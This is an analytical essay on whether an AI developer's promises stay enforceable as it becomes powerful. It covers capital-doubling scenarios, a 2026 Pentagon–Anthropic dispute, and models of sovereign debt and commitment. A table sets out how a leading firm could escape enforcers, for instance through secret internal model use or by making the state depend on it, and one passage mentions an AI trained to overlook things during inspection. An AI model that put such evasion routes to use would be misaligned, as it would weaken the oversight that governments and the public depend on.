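The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. Everyone else owns about $400 trillion of it, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build capital that builds more capital. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world owns.

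The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and passing $400 trillion would take more than eight years, even if nobody else built anything. A larger start helps only a little, because a company that began with $10 trillion would still need to double it about every seven weeks to pass $400 trillion in nine months.

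Davidson now thinks the calculation should start from the much stronger AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. He therefore finds a short enough doubling time more plausible. Overall, the essay concludes that it is plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world. A company has one advantage over a country in that it can coordinate its sales and refuse those that would help others catch up.

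A developer with much less than half the world's capital might already be able to defy everyone it owed, so that threshold is too high for someone relying on its promises. But wealth alone would not put the developer beyond enforcement. While its new factories were multiplying, they would stand on some government's territory, and the company would own them only under that government's law. Davidson points out that the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

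The lead might also be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology, and could then collect what it owed. Davidson describes expansion into space as the main route to a permanent lead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth and a leader could claim much of the rest before anyone else.

### What the enforcers hold

Enforcers can hurt a developer in many ways. The table gives rough judgements of how quickly a leading firm could escape each one, assuming construction continues at about today's speed. Much better AI and robots would shorten these times.

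| Lever | What an enforcer can do now | How a leading firm might escape | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Arrest executives, occupy offices, shut down data centres | Make police and armed forces depend on its AI, or develop its own weapons | Possibly months after a large capability gap opens |
| Chips | Block new chips and the machines that make them | Keep using the chips it has while building its own supply chain | Installed chips last for years; a new supply chain would take many years |
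| Power | Disconnect data centres from the grid | Build its own generators, though most need fuel deliveries | One to several years |
| Land | Refuse permits or confiscate sites | Spread its sites across countries that compete for them | Several years |
| Bank accounts | Freeze or seize money, often within days | Move assets abroad, or trade AI services directly for goods | Months, if sellers want the services badly enough |
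| Licences | Forbid the sale or use of a model | Use the model in secret, or exploit customers' need for it | Immediately, if nobody can inspect its internal use |
| Procurement | Cancel contracts and exclude the firm from government work | Earn its money elsewhere, or become the only adequate supplier | Already possible for income; months to years for dependence |
| Nationalisation | Take over the firm or compel it to serve the state | Make the state depend on it before the state acts | Depends on how much warning the state gets |

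Chip controls act slowly. When a government blocks new chips, the developer's existing chips keep running, so the government can limit the developer's growth for years but cannot make it pay a debt this month. The makers of chips and chip-making equipment also have some bargaining power. A supplier with no real competitor could refuse the leading developer's terms and wait for a better offer from a rival, provided the rival was only months behind.

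Cutting the developer's power works at once but hurts everyone who uses its systems. If hospitals, banks and the army all ran on them, a government might never dare to do it. Dependence can therefore keep an enforcer from acting even when it has every legal and physical means to do so.

One government also controls most of the levers in the table. If the trustees in the running example won their case and the developer resisted, the court officers collecting their money would need police support. A developer that made the national government dependent on it could weaken all of these enforcers at once. Moving its assets abroad would help it only until foreign courts agreed to enforce the judgment.

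### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used several of these levers against Anthropic, a leading developer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

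In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

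Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with it. Losing the Pentagon's own business was a small loss for Anthropic, because its main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about one day's revenue at the company's pace in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was much more dangerous because it reached Anthropic's private customers. According to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a running record of the lawsuit in Washington, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

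The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August Lin ruled that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A week later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the second separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

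The appeals court held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor could now qualify as a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Joel Thayer defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an indispensable supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer's concern is close to Cotra's, although Anthropic asked only to keep terms that the Pentagon had already accepted.

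The government showed that it could seriously harm Anthropic within days, but it also showed signs of depending on the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth allowed six months for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider. The Pentagon kept negotiating immediately after the ban, and by August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, though one would also expect a customer that badly wanted the product to act this way.

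Hegseth could risk his ultimatum because Anthropic had competitors. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", and in February 2026 that was true. If Claude had been the only system able to protect military networks, cutting it off would have endangered the Pentagon more than Anthropic. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can discipline one of several similar firms, but weak evidence that it could discipline a firm with no close rival.

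It also shows that an enforcer may use its power to punish a developer for keeping a promise, as the government did when Anthropic held to its public commitment not to allow two uses of its AI. A member of the public who valued the restriction on surveillance would have wanted the government to have less power over Anthropic, at least in this case.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

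The government was less confrontational when AI began to threaten encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

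*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused their research at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, though the statement is consistent with one. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also defended the research, agreeing with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

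If the companies did pause, they did so without any published order or known penalty. They may have feared the government or agreed with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. If the companies paused because they agreed, the pause is weak evidence that anyone could have forced them to.

The NSA may have more power than the published rules suggest. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. According to Reuters, the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish how the agency would enforce either measure. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of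 advanced encryption programs but eventually failed.

The NSA also seems to have relied on the companies to tell it about their discoveries. An agency cannot ask a company to stop research the agency does not know about. A right to see findings first would help only if companies honored it or inspectors could detect what they withheld.

### Nationalisation and deterrence

Governments might act long before a company could outgrow them. A commenter on Cotra's essay considers a company overpowering the state much less likely than partial or full nationalisation, in which the executive branch would control model releases and much of how developers train their AI. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and the NSA's reported reviews make this more believable. The objection is strongest against Davidson's route, since nobody could hide hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of factories.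 Officials would have much less warning of a capability gap that opened inside a company's data centres over a few months.

Nationalisation might not preserve the promise either. The trustees in the running example would depend on a government that might prefer to keep the profits, and a legislature could end the obligation by changing the law. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so investors would have a claim. But if the government controlled the decisive AI, investors would depend on its willingness to obey its own courts.

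Nuclear weapons might also limit what a company could do. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could make retaliation tolerable, and their doubt applies especially to a developer that has brilliant software but faces a nuclear-armed state. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could conquer the world, but a much weaker reason to expect it to pay its debts. No government would plausibly threaten a nuclear strike over $10 billion owed to a trust, least of all against a company on its own territory. Deterrence might therefore keep states independent without making most of a developer's promises enforceable.

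### Signs that an enforcer is losing its hold

Someone who relies on a developer's promise can watch for changes in the relationship between the developer and those who might enforce it:

1. **Replacing the developer takes longer.** The Pentagon allowed six months in 2026. A longer period next time, or repeated extensions, would suggest deeper dependence.
2. **Only one company can do an essential job.** Defending government networks is the example to watch, because an agency that lost this service could be in danger within hours.
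3. **Punishments come with exceptions.** The government was already discussing new work with Anthropic while defending its ban in court. If it began to exempt its most important uses, the ban would lose much of its force.
4. **Rivals stop making the same discoveries.** Anthropic and OpenAI both found the weaknesses in cryptography. A run of major results that no competitor could match for a year would point to a widening gap.
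5. **The developer keeps its best AI to itself for longer.** Cotra wants companies to sell any model they use internally, partly because a hidden lead is so hard to respond to.
6. **Robots and factories multiply faster.** A doubling time of a year gives governments time to react. A doubling time of one or two months might not.
7. **The enforcer inspects the developer with the developer's own AI.** A regulator in this position could miss whatever the developer had trained the system to overlook.
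8. **The developer ignores a final court order and nothing happens.** This is the clearest sign, but it would come too late for anyone still hoping to negotiate a stronger promise.

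## Calculate when keeping the promise pays

An enforcer may have some power over a developer but too little to make it keep an expensive promise. How much power is enough depends on what the developer would gain by breaking the promise, when the resulting losses would begin and how long they would last. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for governments, because courts can rarely force a government to pay.

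### The basic condition

A purely self-interested promiser keeps its word only if breaking it would cost at least as much as it gained. Later losses count for less, so the promiser multiplies each one by a discount factor, δ, once for every year of delay. If G is the gain today and Lₜ is the loss *t* years from now, the promiser keeps its word when

δL₁ + δ²L₂ + δ³L₃ + … ≥ G

In the running example, the developer owes the trust $10 billion in a year with profits of $150 billion. Suppose profits stay at that level and the discount factor is 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If the developer repudiates the promise, it saves $10 billion this year. Next year's saving is worth $9 billion today, the following year's is worth $8.1 billion, and so on. The total, G, is $10 billion / (1 − 0.9), or $100 billion.

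Now suppose that enforcers can make the developer lose the same amount, L, every year from next year on. The losses add up to

L × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = L × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9L

For 9L to reach $100 billion, L must be at least $11.1 billion. This is slightly more than the $10 billion the developer saves each year because the losses start a year after the savings. If a slow lawsuit delayed the losses until the third year, L would have to be at least $13.7 billion.

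The required loss is much larger if the developer can recover. Suppose most of the damage comes from partners who refuse to deal with it, and it replaces them fast enough to halve the loss each year. The losses then add up to

0.9L₁ × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.9L₁ / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.64L₁

The first year's loss must now be at least $61.1 billion. An enforcer that can impose a large loss on the developer only briefly may therefore have less influence than one that can impose a modest loss for decades.

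A shift in power affects both sides of the inequality, the gain from repudiating and the loss that follows. If the developer's profits rose to $1.1 trillion, it would owe the trust $200 billion a year. The developer would then gain $2 trillion by repudiating, so keeping the promise would pay only if repudiation led to a constant loss of at least $222 billion a year. Losses from a fine or a customer boycott would be unlikely to grow twentyfold as well.

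A developer can also gain more by breaking many promises at once. Suppose it would gain $100 billion from breaking each of ten promises, and any breach would cost it $300 billion in lost business. Breaking one promise would leave it $200 billion worse off, but breaking all ten would leave it $700 billion better off, unless the punishment grew with each additional breach. Someone who compares only their own contract with the available penalties could miss this.

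### When everyone knows the date

Suppose everyone knows that the developer will become more powerful than all its enforcers at the start of year 5. It won't make the payment due in year 4, because the losses from refusing would begin only in year 5, when they would no longer matter.

Whether the developer makes the earlier payments depends on the kind of loss it faces. Suppose its only punishment is that its partners stop trusting it. They already know it will cheat in year 4, so they will not trust it that year whatever it does in year 3. It therefore has no reputation to protect in year 3 and refuses to pay then too. The partners can foresee this as well, so the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to year 2 and year 1, until the developer has no reason to pay even today.

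A court can stop the unravelling because a judge doesn't need to trust the developer. If the judge can take $11.1 billion in year 4 for a payment missed in year 3, the developer still has reason to pay in year 3, and the trust loses only the payments from year 4 on. A slower court would protect the trust less, because if cases took three years, the developer could safely refuse to pay from year 2.

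In practice nobody will know the date so precisely. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance each year of outgrowing everyone. It will stop paying after that in any case, so it should consider only the payments and losses that come before then. Each year of delay now reduces their value to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The constant yearly loss needed to keep the developer paying rises only a little, from $11.1 billion to $12.3 billion. But the expected payments are worth only about $53 billion to the trust, instead of $100 billion. An uncertain date can thus leave the developer with a reason to pay this year, even though it will probably break its promise to the trust eventually.

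### What the threat of lost credit can enforce

Lenders to governments have long been unable to rely on courts, because judges often refuse to hear their cases and even a lender that wins may find nothing to seize. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains that a government might repay anyway because lenders can otherwise refuse to lend to it again.

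A country whose income alternates between 60 in bad years and 140 in good ones can spend 100 every year if it borrows 40 in each bad year and repays 40 in each good one, ignoring interest. In a good year, it will be tempted to keep the 40 and spend 140. But Eaton and Gersovitz assume at this stage that lenders shut out a defaulter forever, so the country would have only 60 to spend in every bad year from then on.

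The gain from defaulting grows with the debt, so well-informed lenders will lend only up to the point where that gain equals the harm from losing credit. If the country's discount factor is 0.9 and it cares equally about each percentage change in its spending, this limit is about 70, so a loan of 40 is safe. If its income alternated between 90 and 110 instead, it would need credit less and so lose less by defaulting. The limit would then be about 9.5, slightly less than the 10 it would need to even out its spending.

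In this simple version nobody defaults, because lenders never offer too much. In reality, incomes are less predictable, and a country could have several bad years in a row just as its debts came due. Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that greater variability has two opposite effects: the country needs future credit more, but it is also more likely to be desperate when it has to repay.

Some of their other results apply more directly to a fast-growing developer. A government that plans to stop borrowing at some point will repudiate its debt as soon as it has to pay back more than it receives, so lenders who know its plan will never lend to it. A rapidly growing country may also have less incentive to repay, since it may not expect to need credit again. Higher interest rates don't solve the problem, because a borrower that doesn't intend to repay has no reason to care about the rate.

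The threat of lost credit fails altogether if the country can provide for its own bad years. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) show that under fairly general conditions, lenders to small countries must rely on direct sanctions rather than a country's reputation for repayment. Suppose the country in the example refuses to repay its 40 in a good year and puts the money in a foreign bank. In the next bad year it withdraws the 40 and spends 100, as it would have with a new loan. In the next good year it puts 40 back. It can spend as much every year as an honest borrower, and it also earns interest. If its bad years are unpredictable, it can use the money to pay in advance for insurance. Lenders who foresee this will not lend unless they can hurt the country in some other way.

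The disagreement is over what a defaulter can do with its money. Eaton and Gersovitz had considered whether a defaulter could save abroad, but thought that creditors might confiscate the deposits. The defaulter might then have to hold gold, which earns nothing, or build something like an irrigation dam to protect its harvests. Bulow and Rogoff's argument holds only if the defaulter has a safe place for its savings and an insurer willing to deal with it.

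A developer that must keep raising money is more like Eaton and Gersovitz's country. OpenAI was in this position when it needed its recapitalisation, and investors could have punished it by refusing to invest. A developer that pays for its own growth is closer to Bulow and Rogoff's country, with retained profits in place of the foreign deposit. Only direct sanctions would hold such a developer to its promises, though a court that could seize its retained profits would still have a powerful sanction.

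However, savings remove only the need for outside funding. A developer with plenty of cash would still be in trouble if the only maker of an essential chip refused to sell to it. Anyone judging whether a self-financing developer will keep a promise should therefore ask which suppliers it cannot replace.

Both arguments treat default as all or nothing, but debtors often bargain. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) models borrowers who can negotiate partial defaults and new repayment schedules, while everyone knows that today's agreement may need renegotiating. Suppose repudiating the whole promise would cost the developer $60 billion in lost business. It would never pay more than that to keep the promise, even though the trust's claim is worth $100 billion. It might offer $50 billion, and the trustees might accept because they would gain nothing from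 the developer's lost business. If the cost of repudiation later fell to $20 billion, the developer could reopen the settlement. It could reduce its debt this way several times without openly breaching its promise.

### Why a stronger party cannot promise to hold back

In the lending models, creditors can do little except punish a borrower after it defaults. A government that sees a developer growing stronger can instead act while it is still able to. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), which builds on James Fearon's 1995 work, explains why two sides might fight even though both know a deal would be better.

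In Powell's model, two sides divide an income every period. Either can fight to secure a share of all future income, but fighting destroys part of it. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Let M₁ be what the rising side can expect from fighting, M₂ what the declining side can expect, and B the total value of all the income. Bargaining breaks down at time *t* if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

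The left side measures how much stronger the rising party is about to become, and the right side measures how much a deal would save by avoiding a fight.

Suppose a government and a developer are dividing $100 billion a year, worth $1 trillion in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the government tried to take over the company by force, the struggle would destroy a fifth of this value, and the winner would get the remaining $800 billion. The developer would have a 30 percent chance of winning today and an 80 percent chance next year.

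The government can expect 70 percent of $800 billion, or $560 billion, if it acts now. To persuade it to wait, the developer could hand over the entire $100 billion this year. But from next year the developer could expect $640 billion from a fight, so nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves at most $360 billion for the government, which is worth $324 billion today. The developer's best believable offer is therefore worth $424 billion, less than the government can expect from acting now. Both would do better with a split of $600 billion for the government and $400 billion for the developer, but neither can make it binding.

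The speed of the change matters. If the developer's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent next year, it could credibly offer $640 billion, and the government would have reason to wait. Powell finds that the same condition explains Fearon's model of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to guarantee its good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

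Few historical cases test this prediction for economic power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that economic shifts large and rapid enough to have this effect are extremely rare. If AI capability grew as fast as some researchers expect, it could cause such a shift. But a firm that took 20 years to grow too powerful for its enforcers to constrain might never give any of them a clear reason to act.

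Fearon also studied bargaining over things that are a source of power, such as strategic territory. In his model, the two sides never fight if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, because the rising side always demands the most that the other will give up without fighting. Powell shows that they can still fight if a single concession makes the rising side suddenly stronger, as when it gains a mountain pass. An enforcer could lose its hold on a developer peacefully by granting one small exemption after another. A contract that made the developer the sole defender of a country's military networks would be more like giving up the mountain pass, and a government that saw this in time might refuse.

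In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that rulers and citizens can't make binding contracts with each other, because a contract needs an enforcer and the ruler controls enforcement. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and make binding contracts will reach an efficient result, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If this applied to politics, citizens could pay a ruler to drop a policy that costs them more than it benefits the ruler. But once paid, the ruler can bring the policy back. If the ruler gives up power first, the citizens gain control of enforcement and can refuse to pay.

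A developer with decisive capability would be in the ruler's position. It could sign any contract the trustees liked, but no one else could enforce it. A government would face the same problem if it offered the developer's owners a permanent share of future profits in exchange for their most powerful systems. After the handover, the owners would depend on the government's goodwill to be paid, so they might refuse a deal that would have benefited everyone. Both kinds of deal are easier to make while an independent court can still enforce them against either side.

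*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested this reasoning in laboratory experiments. Better opportunities to commit led to better results for the group, even when players had to redistribute political power to use them. But only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer that adds one more mild penalty to a weak promise may achieve very little.

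### Which costs make a promise believable

A developer can try to reassure people by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a state could accept to reassure its rivals.

In their model, a state is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. It may be restrained, with no wish to exploit the advantage, or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sends a signal at a cost of *m*, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive state values exploitation at V_D.

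The table applies the four kinds of cost to the running example, in which repudiation gains $100 billion and costs $120 billion. All amounts are in today's money.

| Kind of cost | How the developer might pay it | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Gives $120 billion to charity now | −$120 billion | −$20 billion | Break |
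| Instalment | Funds a safety institute for years, whatever else it does | −$120 billion | −$20 billion | Break |
| Tied hands | Arranges to lose $120 billion later if it breaks its word | $0 | −$20 billion | Keep |
| Recoverable | Deposits $120 billion now and gets it back if it keeps its word | $0 | −$20 billion | Keep |

Sunk and instalment costs don't affect the choice because the developer bears them whether or not it keeps its promise. Nor would a large donation reveal good intentions. In many situations an expensive signal is informative because only a sincere person would pay for it, but Patell and Guest show why that fails here. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack because it can exploit its advantage later, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless. A developer that plans to break its promises once it is strong enough has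 a similar reason to be generous while others can still stop it.

Tied hands and recoverable costs (such as escrow) can work, but only if V_D ≤ *m*, that is, if breaking the promise costs the developer at least as much as it gains. Restrained and aggressive developers then both keep their word, so the trustees never learn which kind they are dealing with, but they don't need to know. If the gain rises to $2 trillion, as it did earlier when the developer's profits grew, the same $120 billion is not enough in any row of the table.

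A tied-hands cost also depends on other people's future behaviour. Unlike a recoverable cost, damage to the promiser's reputation matters only if others still care about the breach and can respond. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. States normally punish one another through repeated dealings, which a dominant state might no longer need.

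Patell and Guest treat the type-shift problem as a probability. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, *c* the rival's cost of fighting now and V_B its loss if the state later exploits its advantage. The rival should hold back only if pV_B ≤ c, which gives

p ≤ c / V_B

A lender to an AI developer faces a similar choice. Suppose it could recall its loan today at a cost of $5 billion, but would lose $100 billion if new managers later refused to repay. It should leave the loan in place only if the chance of refusal is 5 percent or less. If that risk were 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance would pass 5 percent in the sixth year.

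This threshold matters only if the penalty is too small to deter the new managers. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state would also restrain a state that became aggressive later. A developer can therefore deal with both problems by setting a penalty large enough to deter the worst people who might plausibly take control. If the penalty is only large enough to deter its present leaders, the promise may last only while they are in charge.

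### What changes when the promiser is a firm

Patell and Guest focus on governments partly because a government might buy strategic capabilities from AI companies or become closely tied to them. The calculation using their four costs is the same whether a state or a firm makes the promise, but their other conclusions apply less directly to firms.

A developer starts with an advantage over a state because it can still bind itself with an ordinary contract. States have no court above them that can reliably penalize them for breaking a promise, so they have to improvise penalties. But a state promising restraint knows this from the start, whereas a developer and its investors might rely on the courts and discover too late that they also needed another kind of penalty.

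The gain from breaking a single promise is also smaller for a firm. Patell and Guest worry about the spoils of world domination, which might exceed any deposit. A developer that refused to pay the trust would keep 20 percent of its profits above $100 billion. A penalty that grew with those profits could in principle match that gain, however large it became. This advantage shrinks if the developer is considering repudiating everything it owes at once.

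The people who receive a firm's promises are often weaker than a rival state. A nuclear-armed rival can threaten to attack, which gives the United States a strong reason to make it a credible offer. The trustees have no such threat to make, so the developer has little reason to lock up $120 billion for their benefit. It has more reason to satisfy people whose money or permission it needs now. Investors can demand security before they invest, and a government can demand it before approving a merger or a power plant. The public would usually need a government to bargain on its behalf.

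Reputation could also work differently for a developer, because its staff and customers might care about a promise to the public, whereas voters may not care about a promise to a foreign enemy. Shareholders, however, would gain from a broken promise, because they would share the money that the trust lost.

A promise can be useful without removing all doubt. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it and whether it would exploit it. In the earlier example, the lender might see a 20 percent chance that the developer would outgrow its enforcers and, if it did, a 25 percent chance that it would refuse to repay. The combined risk would be 5 percent, just within the limit. Any safeguard that lowered either figure would make the loan worthwhile. But the public cannot recall a loan, and a 5 percent risk may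 be far too high for a promise about safety.

### Where the calculations could mislead

Every result so far assumes that promisers care only about their own gains and losses. In experiments by Galiani and colleagues, people cooperated more than a model of self-interest predicted when their means of commitment were weak, and less than it predicted when those means were strong. Even a small preference for honesty could matter to a very rich firm. A developer that earned $5 trillion a year and owed a fixed $10 billion would keep its word if its leaders thought honesty was worth 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The same preference would do much less to protect a promise to pay 20 percent of profits.

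The numbers are also uncertain. If the $100 billion gain came all at once, for example from keeping an asset that the developer had promised to give away, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the required yearly loss from $11.1 billion to $25 billion. A developer that believed it had to win a race this year or fail might use an even lower factor. Outsiders can estimate fines and payments from documents, but they can only guess how heavily a company's leaders discount the future.

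The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Powell describes cases in which factions within a state cannot make binding promises to one another, so the state enters a war it would have avoided if it had acted as one person. Companies have factions as well. A chief executive with 2 percent of the stock would gain about $2 billion when the company gained $100 billion, but might go to prison for defying a court. An enforcer that could no longer hurt the company might therefore still deter the person who had to give the order. But executives who expected to sell their shares and leave within a year might break a promise that the company would have done better to keep.

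## Compare with governments that borrow and cannot be forced to repay

Courts can seldom seize much from a government that stops paying its foreign lenders, yet people have lent to governments for centuries. The record suggests that a government is more likely to repay if it needs to borrow again, if its creditors have political power within the country, or if a court can interfere with something it values. An AI developer has similar reasons to keep its promises today, but decisive capability could remove all of them.

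### Why bankers kept lending to Philip II

King Philip II of Spain ruled from 1556 to 1598, spent almost all of that time at war, and stopped payments to his bankers four times. His debts came to about 60 percent of the country's annual output. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 to find out why anyone kept lending to him.

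Philip needed these loans because his income was irregular. Silver from the Americas supplied 40 percent of it in some years and almost none in others. He also could not safely save for the bad years, which Bulow and Rogoff's argument assumes a defaulter can do. In 1567, for example, a banker in Milan took a deposit of 300,000 ducats from him and failed to return it.

Genoese bankers provided about two-thirds of the money. In September 1575 Philip suspended payment on loans worth almost twice his yearly revenue, and the Genoese stopped lending. His officials offered several of the largest bankers better terms on their old loans in return for new ones, but never reached a deal. Drelichman and Voth think the bankers held together because they often lent jointly and held bonds as security for one another's loans. If one had settled privately, the others could have seized his collateral.

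Bankers outside the group didn't step in. Philip had exempted the Fuggers, a German banking family, from the suspension, but they made him no new loans until 1580. Hans Fugger warned his brother in 1576 that the Spaniards would "suck us dry and exploit our position". The king needed more than the Fuggers could lend, so he would eventually have to make peace with the Genoese, and he could then default on the Fuggers. Economists call this a "cheat-the-cheater" mechanism. Philip settled in 1577, repaying an average of 62 percent of what he owed, and the bankers gave him a large new loan.

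The Genoese had also tried a direct sanction by refusing to transfer money to the Spanish army in Flanders, but the contracts suggest that the army's funding did not fall. Other bankers moved 2.1 million ducats to Flanders during the two-year suspension, and the Crown shipped nearly 400,000 more in coin. That was about 1.25 million a year, compared with 1.1 million a year in the previous four years. The army mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp, and Conklin, an earlier historian, argued that this disaster forced the king to settle. Drelichman and Voth blame the disaster on a collapse of authority after the Spanish governor died, not the sanction.

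Other bankers could profitably replace the Genoese in transferring money but not in lending it, so the transfer ban failed and the lending ban held. A boycott of an AI developer might also hold or fail. If the developer in the running example stopped paying the trust, its chip supplier would have little reason to fear being next, since the developer could keep paying for chips on time. A developer that could make its own chips and pay for its own growth would have nothing to fear from a boycott.

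### Lenders can profit from broken promises

Philip's bankers did well out of him. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *Serial defaults, serial profits*, worked through nearly 5,000 handwritten pages of contracts to reconstruct what each banker paid out and received, month by month. They then calculated the average yearly return under three assumptions about the defaults of 1575 and 1596:

| What the king did | Average return per year |
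|---|---|
| Kept every contract to the letter | 19.7% |
| Settled on the terms he actually agreed | 15.5% |
| Repaid nothing that was outstanding at either default | 7.0% |

The king's long-term bonds, which the bankers could have bought instead, paid about 7.1 percent. Only five of the 60 families that lent to him lost money. The Maluenda brothers lost about 5 percent a year on a loan they made in 1595, shortly before the last default, but their loans to Philip earned 20.6 percent overall.

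A banker who lent 100 ducats every year at 20 percent, and got back only 62 in one year out of ten, would gain 180 ducats in the nine good years and lose 38 in the bad one, for an average profit of about 14 percent a year. In effect, the extra interest the king paid in ordinary years bought him the right to repay less in a crisis.

Lenders to other governments have had similar experiences. NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* counts seven Greek defaults since 1826, nine by Venezuela and ten by Mexico. It reports on a study by Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch, who collected about 220,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency bonds from 91 countries, traded in London and New York between 1815 and 2016. A portfolio of all these bonds would have earned 6.77 percent a year after inflation, about as much as stocks. The economists also examined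 more than 300 debt restructurings and found that governments rarely repudiated a debt completely, and that in the median case creditors lost less than half of what they were owed.

These figures are encouraging for investors but are weaker evidence that governments keep their word. Someone who buys a bond for 50 cents on the dollar and eventually receives 70 cents has made a 40 percent profit, even though the government promised to pay a dollar. Investors also choose which governments to lend to and at what price. The trust cannot make those choices, because it has one claim on one developer, and it receives no high interest payments in good years to make up for a default.

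### Reputation against gunboats

Economists disagree about whether governments repay mainly to protect their credit or because they fear other punishments. Michael Tomz argued in a 2007 book that reputation matters more. As Drelichman and Voth summarise it, he found that direct sanctions are rare, and that countries that kept paying in the 1930s worried about future loans rather than invasions or trade bans. Investors' handbooks at the time discussed each borrower's repayment history, not its exposure to trade sanctions.

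On the other side, Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier found that armed intervention by the United States in Latin America affected the prices of government bonds there. Creditors have used force, or something close to it. After the Ottoman Empire defaulted in the 1870s, it had to let a council of its foreign bondholders collect several of its taxes. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902, partly over unpaid debts and partly over injuries to their citizens. In 1905 American officials took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses and set aside 55 percent of the revenue for its creditors.

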